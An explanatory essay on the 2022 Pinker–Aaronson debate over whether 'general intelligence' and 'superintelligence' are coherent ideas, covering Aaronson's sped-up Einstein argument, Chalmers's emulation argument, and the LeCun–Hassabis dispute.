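# Is "general intelligence" a coherent idea, and does one possible superintelligence make the rest engineering?

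## The 2022 exchange and the ideas behind it

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), "general intelligence" is the disputed idea of a single capacity that serves a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. "Superintelligence" means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains of interest. Both people who hope for such machines and people who fear them mostly assume that the two terms refer to something real. In the summer of 2022, Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, publicly debated whether they do. Pinker complained that nobody had ever said what general intelligence would consist of. Aaronson admitted that he had no definition either, but he thought that one clear example of a superintelligent machine would serve instead.

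### GPT-3 and the emails

The exchange arose from GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to continue a piece of text) that the company OpenAI released in 2020. It wrote fluent prose but also made silly mistakes, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis went looking for. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who took the other side, recalled one of these mistakes years later in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. By his account, the models of the day could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. The questions were whether such failures would disappear as companies "scaled" the models, giving them more text and more parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and whether enough scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system of roughly human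 breadth and level.

Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, describes an email exchange on these questions among himself, Alexander, Pinker, Marcus, Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities and the other four by its blunders, though Hofstadter was also terrified of what such systems would become. By Aaronson's account, the two camps hardly disagreed about GPT-3 itself. Everyone said both that it was mind-boggling and that it was just a text predictor, but they differed over which point to end on. Marcus and Alexander had offered bets on what AI would be able to do by 2030, and Aaronson noticed that their probabilities were closer together than their rhetoric suggested.

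What he did find, once he had cleared the agreements away, was a real dispute over whether "general intelligence" is a coherent concept.

### The texts, in order

Pinker had written up his thoughts as an essay and asked whether "either of the Scotts" would like to post it. Aaronson posted it on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, on the same page as his own response and Pinker's reply. Steven Pinker's website (2022) lists the debate under 27 June. In the essay, Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. Aaronson responded with the example of a simulated Einstein thinking a thousand times faster than the original, which Pinker attacked in his reply. Aaronson answered once more in the comments.

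A second round followed in July. Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, had published a response to Pinker, and Aaronson relays her point in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker had defended *g*, the statistical factor that psychologists extract from people's positively correlated scores on different mental tests. Constantin asked why *g* shouldn't measure something that still makes sense some way beyond the highest human scores. (Aaronson pointed out that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had discussed the same question at length in his 2008 doctoral thesis.) Pinker answered that *g* is useful for comparing people but irrelevant to AI. Aaronson posted the answer with a short response, and further remarks by Pinker appeared in the comments with Aaronson's replies. This round was online by 23 July, the date of a blog post about it, *Steven Pinker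 and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022).

Neither man had seen GPT-4 or any later model, and some of what they wrote about the near future is now dated. Pinker doubted that each larger model would stop making the previous one's mistakes. Alexander replied in a 2026 letter that GPT-4 could add up the trophies and that GPT-5 could do harder problems. Alexander is a party to the dispute, but he has the stronger case on this narrow forecast, and Pinker has conceded some of it. A Chinese news summary, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, reports that Pinker admitted underestimating how capable language models would become. He has not changed his view of the concept. In an interview quoted in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, he called AGI incoherent in the same way as a "general machine". He reopened the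 argument in September 2026 in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, and returned to intelligence, among other subjects, that November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*.

This isn't necessarily stubbornness, because Pinker's 2022 essay had already said that the blunders vanishing would not show that the models were approaching AGI, "whatever that is". He thinks general intelligence is not a single thing, and a better score on arithmetic puzzles cannot refute that view.

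### Why it mattered to them

Both men connected the question with AI safety. Pinker feared that people who imagine intelligence as a "wonder stuff", which a machine might have far too much of, would worry about the wrong things. He took seriously the dangers of particular systems. A system that replaces workers may cause mass unemployment, one that sorts people by their data may sort them unfairly, and one that is good at fooling people will be used by someone who wants to fool them. He expected each danger to need its own mixture of policies and patches, much as falls, fires and drownings do. Aaronson was about to take a year away from quantum computing to work at OpenAI on the theoretical foundations of AI safety, and Pinker doubted that such abstract foundations would be useful.

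In the comments, Aaronson supposed, as a concession to Pinker, that every AI has a narrow goal, such as proving one famous conjecture or making one hit romantic comedy. He also supposed that for any such goal, the AI outdoes the best people in the world. Humans would then be living in something like a giant preschool or retirement home run by AI, even if no AI had that as its goal. This scenario requires AIs to excel at a long list of tasks, but it doesn't require a definition of general intelligence. So at least part of the disagreement about danger would remain whether or not the term is coherent.

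### The questions inside the argument

Pinker's essay opens by separating two questions that people tended to conflate. The scientific question is whether human beings think and speak the way GPT-3 does. The engineering question is whether the way to better, more humanlike AI is to scale up models like GPT-3 rather than add different machinery, such as a database of knowledge and a system for reasoning with propositions. The questions are related, since a model that cannot do what people do with language is a poor theory of how people do it, and a task that the model fails may point to a mechanism that the mind has and the model lacks. But they can have different answers, just as an aeroplane can fly without explaining how birds do.

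Pinker answered no to the scientific question, and he based this on more than blunders. GPT-3 was trained on about half a trillion words, which he estimated as 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child becomes fairly good at language in three. The model learned from text alone, whereas children need people and surroundings to make sense of what they hear. The hearing children of deaf parents, for example, do not pick up spoken language from radio and television. Baby talk also doesn't resemble the output of a half-trained GPT. Aaronson did not take up these points. Like Pinker, he expected AI to borrow from nature where that helped and to depart from it elsewhere, so a machine could be unlike a human mind and still count for his purposes.

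The quarrel starts with the engineering question of whether scaling will "get us to" AGI. Pinker declined to answer it in that form because he thought it was probably ill-conceived, since he saw no such place to get to. The engineering question depends on a conceptual one, because it makes sense to ask whether anybody can build a general intelligence or a superintelligence, by scaling or any other method, only if the idea itself is sound.

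Pinker and Aaronson did not notice until July that they were using "coherent" differently. Pinker had said that one could define superintelligence, and even recognise it on sight, without its being "coherent in the sense of being physically realizable", just as one could with a miracle or a perpetual motion machine. Aaronson replied that by "coherent" he basically meant that we would recognise the thing if we saw it. By that standard, a perpetual motion machine is coherent even though physics rules it out, but a square circle is not. Pinker distrusted this test because somebody could claim that he would recognise a square circle too. He restated his view that superintelligence corresponds to no actual phenomenon and is a projection of "our own unconstrained imagination".

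Aaronson took this for a big departure from what Pinker had seemed to be saying in June, and he seems right that the objection had changed. A good definition would answer the complaint that nobody can say what the word means, but not the complaint that nothing in the world fits the word. Readers of the exchange have to ask at nearly every paragraph which complaint Pinker is making.

### General intelligence

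A plumber might also bake bread at the weekend, find her way around a foreign city and settle a quarrel between two children. She achieves very different goals in very different surroundings, whereas a chess program, however strong, achieves only one. Nobody in the debate denied that people have this breadth. The dispute was over whether the plumber's successes all come from one capacity or from many.

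It is easy to assume that a broad ability must be a unified one, and the common definitions of intelligence do not prevent this mistake. Pinker proposed that intelligence is something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper from the University of California, Riverside, defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. This is close to Pinker's definition with breadth added, but the paper denies that the ability is a unified capacity. So a person can keep the term "general intelligence" and still agree with Pinker that it is not a unified capacity, which was the point he cared about most.

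### Superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He also forecast that someone would more probably than not build such a machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), but nobody did.

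Most later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. A pocket calculator is not superintelligent, because it beats everyone at only one thing. Bostrom also excludes large companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person could, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than a human brain at many things. For example, he notes that you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

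Both definitions rely on a comparison with people, but neither provides a scale for it. "Much smarter" depends on the reader already having a notion of smartness, which is why Pinker called most characterisations of AGI circular. Bostrom's definition concerns performance, not internal workings, so a single system containing a thousand separate mechanisms, each excellent at its own job, might satisfy it. Pinker's view that intelligence is many mechanisms therefore does not by itself rule out a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, though it does undercut the idea that increasing a single quantity would produce one.

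### Normative models

Pinker said that a "normative model" was missing, meaning a precise account of what an ideal performer would do that real performers can be judged against. Probability theory is the standard example. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and that a test flags 90 per cent of the sick and 10 per cent of the healthy. It will flag 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones, so someone with a positive result has a 9 in 108 chance, about 8 per cent, of being ill. Many people would guess 90 per cent, and the theory shows how far off they are.

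Pinker objected that no logician had produced anything like this for general intelligence. He thought that even Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, had replaced the question with a different one, whether a machine can fool an observer. Aaronson freely acknowledged that he himself had no principled definition of either term.

### Minds as computations

Aaronson's alternative to a definition relies on the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is computation, so a computer running the same computation would think the same thoughts. On this view, simulated thinking is real thinking, just as a simulated addition of 17 and 25 is real addition and gives 42, whereas a simulated storm gets nobody wet. Aaronson assumed that Pinker accepted the theory, and Pinker's reply did not challenge that assumption.

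If the theory is right, whole-brain emulation is at least one conceivable way to build a machine with human abilities without understanding intelligence. An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. For example, an emulation made by recording every neuron and connection in a chess teacher's brain would give the same advice about your opening as the teacher would.

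Bostrom had tried to estimate how much computing this would take. He assumed 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 5,000 synapses each, signals crossing each synapse about 100 times a second, and 5 bits per signal. That gives 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he rounded to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had estimated 10<sup>14</sup>, a thousand times lower than Bostrom's figure, by working out how much computing it takes to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. Bostrom acknowledged that nobody knew how much of a neuron's detail a simulation must preserve, but he thought it likely that much simpler units would do. His estimate also covers only running an emulation, not finding out how the brain in question is wired.

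### The two positions

Pinker argues that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each good at some problems and not at others, and that "general intelligence" names none of them. He concludes that larger models are not steps toward a superintelligence and that the future will bring "just better and better gadgets".

Aaronson argued that the word "superintelligence" doesn't need a definition, because almost anyone would apply it to a machine that said whatever Einstein would say, a thousand times faster. Since such a machine is possible in principle, he argued, whether people can achieve superintelligence is "merely" an engineering question. The quotation marks around "merely" are his, and he allowed that someone could accept the whole argument and still think superintelligence is millennia away.

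## The case that "general intelligence" names no single thing

### Many goals, many intelligences

Pinker's argument against general intelligence rests on his own definition of intelligence. In the June essay on Aaronson's blog, it runs roughly like this:

1. The usual descriptions of AGI are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" unexplained, and a power to solve any problem at all would be magic.
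2. If intelligence is a mechanism, it is something like the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. To use information is to perform computations that follow logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. To attain a goal usually means balancing several, since goals trade off.
3. A goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent in itself (a point Pinker takes from David Hume), so something outside the system has to supply it. Natural selection did this for people.
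4. No physical system can foresee everything about its world, "down to the last butterfly wing-flap".
5. Therefore "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments".

His example for the second step is basketball. A strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that is smart under NBA rules may be stupid under college rules. So nobody can judge how intelligent a strategy is without knowing the goal and the environment. Pinker also saw no practical reason to want one system for everything, and asked who cares whether the best autonomous driver would also make a good babysitter.

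The charge of circularity is less serious than it sounds, because people competently use many words they can't define. Four scholars at the University of California, San Diego made this point about general intelligence in 2026, writing that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Humans are a paradigm case of general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it. But these clear cases don't settle the ones in between. The four also conclude, as Johnson reports for the university, that current language models have general intelligence, which many people who agree with them about humans and calculators would deny.

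The argument depends mostly on step 5. Andrew Gauthier, a commenter on Aaronson's post, accepted Pinker's definition but thought Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces it. One basketball player can work out how to play under both sets of rules, and can also drive a car, empty a dishwasher and look after a child, though not equally well. Gauthier said that when people talk about general intelligence, they mean the world itself as the environment. He also doubted that a system with a narrow goal could manage with only narrow knowledge, because a robot that has learned only about dishwashers will have trouble when a cat jumps on the counter or a child stands in the way.

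Gauthier seems right that the conclusion doesn't follow. A satnav uses the same method for every destination even though it can't choose the destination itself, so the fact that goals come from outside doesn't show that each goal needs its own intelligence. The lack of clairvoyance rules out a system that does perfectly everywhere, but a system can do well in many places without being perfect. To get to "as many intelligences", Pinker needs a further premise, that different goals require different mechanisms. He does believe this, since he describes intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, but it is an empirical claim about how minds work and doesn't follow from his definition. Gauthier's reply doesn't refute it either, because the basketball player, though one system, might still have a hundred separate mechanisms in her head.

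### Superman and the computer

In Aaronson's July post, Pinker compared "superintelligence" with "superpower". We can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision or enormous strength, and recognise Superman if we meet him, without there being a single physiology that provides all these abilities. Nor does it follow that athletes could acquire them by taking more and more steroids, even though steroids increase speed and strength. Some machines fly and others detect X-rays, but they rely on different technologies, and the idea of a "superpower" would be useless to anyone trying to understand them.

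Aaronson answered that someone from a few centuries ago might well say that people now have superpowers, such as summoning any of several billion others onto a handheld screen. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about the computer and asking why anyone would bundle talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations into one device, as if a single "superpower" made them all possible.

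This is a good counterexample to Pinker's comparison, because one mechanism, the execution of stored instructions, makes them all possible. But it only partly succeeds, because programmers still had to write the calendar and the music player separately. A defender of Pinker could therefore say that the hardware is general and the abilities are gadgets. The important question for AI is how much a system can learn once and then use everywhere, and we can't answer it by comparing AI to Superman or a computer.

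### Austen and Ramanujan

Ernest Davis objected to the idea of a single quantity for a different reason. Aaronson had described a community of great thinkers running as software, and had said that if Davis merely declined to call this "superintelligence", they disagreed only about a choice of words "of no great interest to me". Davis replied, in the comments on Aaronson's June post, that the words did matter. He thought it an error, "and not an innocuous one", to treat intelligence as a single quantity that people of exceptional accomplishment have the most of. He doubted that the exceptional gifts of Jane Austen, Chopin, Emily Dickinson, William James or Rachel Carson were in any way like those of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan.

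Davis offered no evidence for this beyond the people he named, though those examples are fairly persuasive. His claim also covers only what made these people exceptional. Austen and Ramanujan could have differed completely in that respect and still shared many abilities with unexceptional people, such as working memory and the ability to learn from a book. Whether people's scores on different tests point to a common ability is a separate, statistical question. Still, if Davis is right, calling a machine "more intelligent than Einstein" doesn't mean much until somebody says what it is better at.

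Aaronson answered that once AIs could prove the Riemann hypothesis, design new fusion reactors from a vague description and produce literary masterpieces by the thousand, the future would belong more to them than to us. He admitted that he had no knockdown argument for this. His answer did not defend a common quality, and it is consistent with what Davis said about talent, since the mathematical AI and the literary one could be as unlike as Ramanujan and Austen.

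### A matter of degree with no single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel start from almost the same definition as Pinker but conclude that general intelligence exists and comes in degrees. They reject the "linear model", in which thinking things stand in a line from less to more intelligent. A summary on Schwitzgebel's blog illustrates the model with nematodes, frogs, cats and apes, in ascending order.

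To rank every creature and machine on a single line of intelligence, somebody would have to divide thinking into types of task, weight each type, score every creature and machine on each one, and combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a "Model X" that gives some system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

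The choice of weights can determine which of two systems scores higher overall. Suppose system A scores 9 out of 10 at chess and 2 at looking after a toddler, while system B scores 4 and 6. If *w* is the share of the total weight given to chess, A's overall score is 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) and B's is 4*w* + 6(1 − *w*). A scores higher if *w* is more than 4/9 and B does if it is less, but no fact about A or B determines what *w* should be.

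A third system, C, that scores 10 and 8 would beat both of the others whatever *w* is. The lack of a correct weighting is a problem only when each system is better than the other at something. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which greatly exceeds people in nearly all domains, would outscore people on almost any weighting, so the argument against a single scale doesn't make "superintelligence" meaningless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do doubt that one is coming, but their doubt rests on a forecast that AI will remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, for as long as its architecture differs from ours.

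Critics also object to "human-level" as a standard, first because it shifts. Chess counted as a pinnacle of the intellect until machines mastered it. More recently, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. The second objection is that the standard favours whatever people happen to be good at. Humans can't detect electric fields in water, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. Apes presumably have some general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the benchmark.

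Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree with Pinker, but less than his word "meaningless" suggests. All three start from the variety of goals and environments, but Pinker concludes that there are many intelligences, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that there is one property with a great many dimensions. They would agree with him that nobody can be said to have 40 per cent more of it. But they also say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and that comparison makes sense only if "general" means something. Their view also limits what either camp could conclude from GPT-3's blunders. People fall for optical illusions and are still considered generally intelligent, so a bizarre mistake by an AI doesn't show that it has no general intelligence. A high IQ score also doesn't show that an AI has the abilities that usually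 accompany such a score in people.

One can go further than Pinker. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum between "realists", who think intelligence is one universal capacity, and "pluralists", who think it is many capacities, each tied to its context. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distances and directions they have travelled. This suits featureless ground but would be disastrous in a forest, where an animal does better with landmarks. A realist says both animals are solving one problem, path planning, by different methods. A thoroughgoing pluralist replies that the "one problem" exists only in the mind of the person studying them.

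Oldenburg and colleagues point out that, on this view, every surviving species counts as intelligent because its cognitive strategy works in its own niche, so the word no longer distinguishes anything. Pinker avoids the worst of this problem because his definition lets him call a basketball strategy stupid, given a goal and a set of rules. On risk, however, he is close to the pluralists, who expect many dangers that need separate remedies, whereas realists worry mainly about superintelligence.

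### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI had a similar argument. The Decoder, in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that the concept "makes absolutely no sense" because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. He said our sense of being general is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, at which "we suck" because our brains don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves.

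Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis claimed only that a general system could, in principle, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains and today's large AI models roughly fit this description because they are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program). He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

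Hassabis conceded that the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about the limits of all-purpose learning methods, matters in practice, and that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning. LeCun has conceded more, saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". In a LessWrong discussion, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, one participant remarked that most people would call that AGI. The discussion also includes the suggestion that a reasonable version of LeCun's complaint would be purely about terminology.

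LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis at more length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, because they think humans have neither. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, they argue that its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

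Both sides seem to have picked a standard that makes their case too easy. An ordinary laptop with unlimited storage could also compute anything computable, given the right program, and nobody thinks this makes it intelligent. The difficult part is finding the program, and being a Turing machine doesn't help with that. On the other hand, almost all the possible problems that people can't handle are ones nobody will ever want to solve, so we learn little from failing at them about whether a plumber who can also bake, navigate and make peace between children has a wide range of abilities.

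### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They argue that a checklist of existing skills wouldn't work because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited.

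They also argue that AI can be extremely useful without being general, since people are useful and, by their account, aren't general. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made its gains by concentrating on that one problem. Training a system on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but it can also hurt when they compete for capacity. Their slogan is therefore that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. They allow an exception for a system that has specialised parts and sends each job to the right one. That is quite a large exception, since it would let a single system do both jobs. The question would then be how the system works inside, as it was with the basketball player.

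The proposal is clearer than "AGI" in one respect, because it separates learning to do something from already being able to do it. But it doesn't get rid of generality. A machine that could learn to outdo people at every human task would have general intelligence by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, and by most other people's. Speed of learning doesn't provide a single scale, either. One system might learn chess in a day and plumbing in a year, and another the reverse. Somebody would again have to decide how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined "utility", and call the choice of definition largely orthogonal to their argument. The choice seems more important than that, because it would determine which skills count and how heavily.

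### Danger and usefulness without a scale

Someone can accept nearly all of the sceptics' case and still ask why it matters. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* calls the objection a quibble and borrows a joke from a spoof paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The joke is that it makes no sense to speak of a machine larger than a human, because there is no single accepted measure of largeness and one could use height, weight or volume. But a lorry is larger than a person on all three measures, so nobody has to choose among them.

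AGI Friday proposes defining AGI as the point at which we can no longer find any way that AI is less capable than people. It admits that adult humans don't beat chimpanzees at everything, but says its argument doesn't depend on their doing so. Humans can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the Moon. Chimpanzees survive because humans let them, and what they do better than humans doesn't help them. This argument is better than the definition because it requires only that some set of abilities be enough to reshape the world.

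The set might be small. Joshua Zelinsky, another commenter on Aaronson's June post, pointed out that an AI capable of wiping people out with self-replicating nanotechnology wouldn't need to write novels or understand politics. The example is far-fetched, as he said, but the same reasoning applies to any ability that is dangerous on its own.

A definition of general intelligence can also be useful without a scale. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who placed himself between Pinker and Aaronson, suggested in the same comments defining a "useful general intelligence" as a system that would make an above-average worker in 80 per cent of professions, starting with jobs that people can do remotely. Counting professions is an arbitrary way to weigh abilities, but an employer or a government could still learn a lot from the count. Barak thought a single system could plausibly meet this definition,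 partly because the same models were already good at both code and prose.

Kenny Easwaran, a professor who helped AGI Friday work out its argument, disagrees with part of it. He thinks that AI systems, however skilled they become, will keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for the systems themselves. They may learn to work around their weaknesses, much as people turn on the light before entering a dark room. But he expects a system that attempts something really big to run into trouble with something it is very bad at. He thinks the risk to human survival remains, but that the danger would look weirder than it does in stories where the AI smoothly solves every problem.

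## The argument from a sped-up simulation of Einstein

Aaronson tried to show, without using a scale or definition of intelligence, that superintelligence is possible. He offered a proof of principle, a single example showing that a kind of thing is possible but not how to build it at reasonable cost.

### The premises

In the June post, Aaronson states the argument in a few sentences. Written out step by step, it runs:

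1. Nobody in the debate has a principled definition of "superintelligence".
2. Almost everybody would still call a machine superintelligent if it said whatever Einstein would say in a given situation, while thinking a thousand times faster.
3. Thinking is computation, so a computer that simulated Einstein's brain neuron by neuron would think what he would have thought.
4. A computer can run the same computation faster.
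5. Therefore a machine that almost everybody would call superintelligent is possible in principle.
6. Therefore whether people can achieve superintelligence is "merely" an engineering question, not a philosophical one.

Aaronson argues from an example because a definition is missing. His claim about what people would say lets him apply the word to something without spelling out what it means. Everybody could recognise a genie too, but the claim about computation gives a reason to think that a simulated Einstein, unlike a genie, is possible. Copying a human mind yields only a human mind, so Aaronson also needs the speed-up, which he justifies briefly by saying that if an AI Einstein is possible, then it can be sped up. That seems fair as far as it goes. A computation is a series of steps, and nothing in the series fixes how long each step takes, so a long division comes out the same whether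 you spend a minute on it or a week.

Nobody knows the detailed structure of Einstein's brain. Aaronson says we might have known it if the pathologist who took the brain had used cold formaldehyde instead of warm. He calls this irrelevant, which is correct for a claim about what is possible in principle.

### Why he copied a known mind

In the first comment under the post, Aaronson explained that he chose a sped-up Einstein over the simpler idea of a machine better at physics than Einstein because he didn't want to posit anything that might be impossible. Einstein existed, so a mind with his talent is possible. If thinking is computation, a machine with his talent is possible too, and the only thing left to add is speed.

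Aaronson's example answers one of Pinker's complaints, that scientific progress depends on looking for theories in the right places, which takes quality of intelligence and not just speed. Aaronson called that a "switcheroo", because a copy of Einstein would have Einstein's knack for looking in the right places before anybody sped it up. How much further the extra speed would take him is a separate question. But because the example is so cautious, it can show only that a faster Einstein is possible, not that a mind with deeper insight than Einstein's is.

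### A thousand years of thought in one

At a thousand times human speed, a year of thought takes about 8.8 hours and ten years take 3.7 days. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and completed general relativity in 1915. If somebody gave the simulated Einstein the physics known in 1904, and if thinking was what took the time, he would finish special relativity in a long working day and general relativity within a week. This agrees with Aaronson's estimate of a few hours and then a few days. In a year, the simulation would have the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years "in peak mental condition", since software doesn't age.

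The same speedup would make the outside world seem very slow to the simulated Einstein. Aaronson puts him in a comfortable simulated study and lets him talk to human physicists and propose experiments to them. A ten-minute wait for a physicist's answer would feel to him like a week, and a six-month experiment would feel like 500 years. Aaronson admits that the waiting would be excruciating.

Bostrom had already imagined minds faster than Aaronson's Einstein. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage of his in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. To the slower emulation, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. To Aaronson's Einstein, a fall of one metre would seem to take about seven and a half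 minutes.

### Many thinkers and many copies

Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was wrong about quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he declared that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Pinker doubted that anyone would call a system superintelligent for making such pronouncements in seconds instead of years. He has a point about a lone Einstein, at least if "superintelligent" means excelling in nearly all domains, as it does in Bostrom's usage, because running Einstein faster would not give him skills he lacked, such as writing good dialogue.

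The second part of the original argument meets this objection. Aaronson adds the mathematicians John von Neumann and Ramanujan, Jane Austen, and Pinker himself, all running a thousand times faster and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves and of other scientists and artists. (A thousand copies at that speed would do a million years of thinking in a year, although this is not the same as one mind thinking for a million years.) He asks whether these minds would quickly become the main intellectual force on Earth, leaving people little to do except understand their ideas and carry them out. If so, he thinks that is enough to call them superintelligences. He grants that they would still have limited power over the physical world, and says their lead over us would not be exactly like our lead over chimpanzees, "but not exactly unlike it either".

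When Ernest Davis objected to the Einstein example, Aaronson conceded that it might have been unfortunate, because it had led people to think he believed in the unlimited power of a lone genius. He asked Davis to imagine clicking a button to get a new novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, then clicking again to get a paper good enough for a leading computer science conference. The same community could automate the routine jobs, until only plumbers, nurses and others who deal with the physical world still had work.

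Another commenter, Bob Koerner, argued that a mind depends heavily on the data it takes in. An Einstein who grew up in the Germany of the 1920s might lack the experiences that made the real one want to solve deep problems in physics. Aaronson completely agreed that the data matters at least as much as the hardware and software, but pointed out that people could try many different upbringings, for Einstein or for von Neumann, and keep the best results. Unlike the original example, this selection might produce a better physicist than the historical Einstein, though nothing guarantees that it would.

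Late in the same thread, a commenter called Alex argued that clock speed is not the interesting part of intelligence. If we ignore it, he said, we already have a community of brilliant people, namely science, and he asked whether that was "really so super". In the clearest statement of his position, Aaronson replied that his point had seemed to him almost too obvious to spell out, yet others found it obviously false, so they were probably discussing different questions. He cared about what would happen once AIs became much more powerful, not about the definition of a word. He allowed that it isn't entirely wrong to call science a superintelligence. But suppose that data centres could run a billion processes, each with the insight of the mathematician Terence Tao or the physicist Edward Witten, or the talent of Philip Roth or the Beatles, all communicating and working at superhuman speed.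 It seemed obvious to him that all important intellectual and artistic work would then pass to the AIs, and he was still waiting for somebody to explain why it wouldn't.

This restatement is better than the original, but it is a different argument. It depends on how far thinking alone can change the world, rather than on whether almost everybody would use the word "superintelligent". Aaronson had already told Davis that this was the entire question about AGI, "or nearly so". In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom called human brain power arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, a billion Taos would transform everything, but if the chief limit is something else, such as laboratories or money, they would spend much of their time waiting for it.

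### Chalmers's argument from emulation

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had used brain emulation in a similar way twelve years earlier. David Chalmers, a philosopher, distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His emulation argument has three premises:

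1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long, by which he means within centuries.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. He predicts that emulation will happen, which is a stronger claim than Aaronson's that it could. But his conclusion covers only human-level AI. To go further, Chalmers wants an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Emulation isn't obviously extendible, because beyond a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it match the brain more closely.

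Chalmers would also reject speed as a way past the human level, because he assumes that speed and intelligence are independent. By that standard, an Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster is exactly as intelligent as Einstein. Chalmers does think that emulations on fast hardware, or in large clusters, might help people find another route to AI+ much sooner. He and Aaronson both think superintelligence is possible, but they would disagree about whether Aaronson's first example qualifies.

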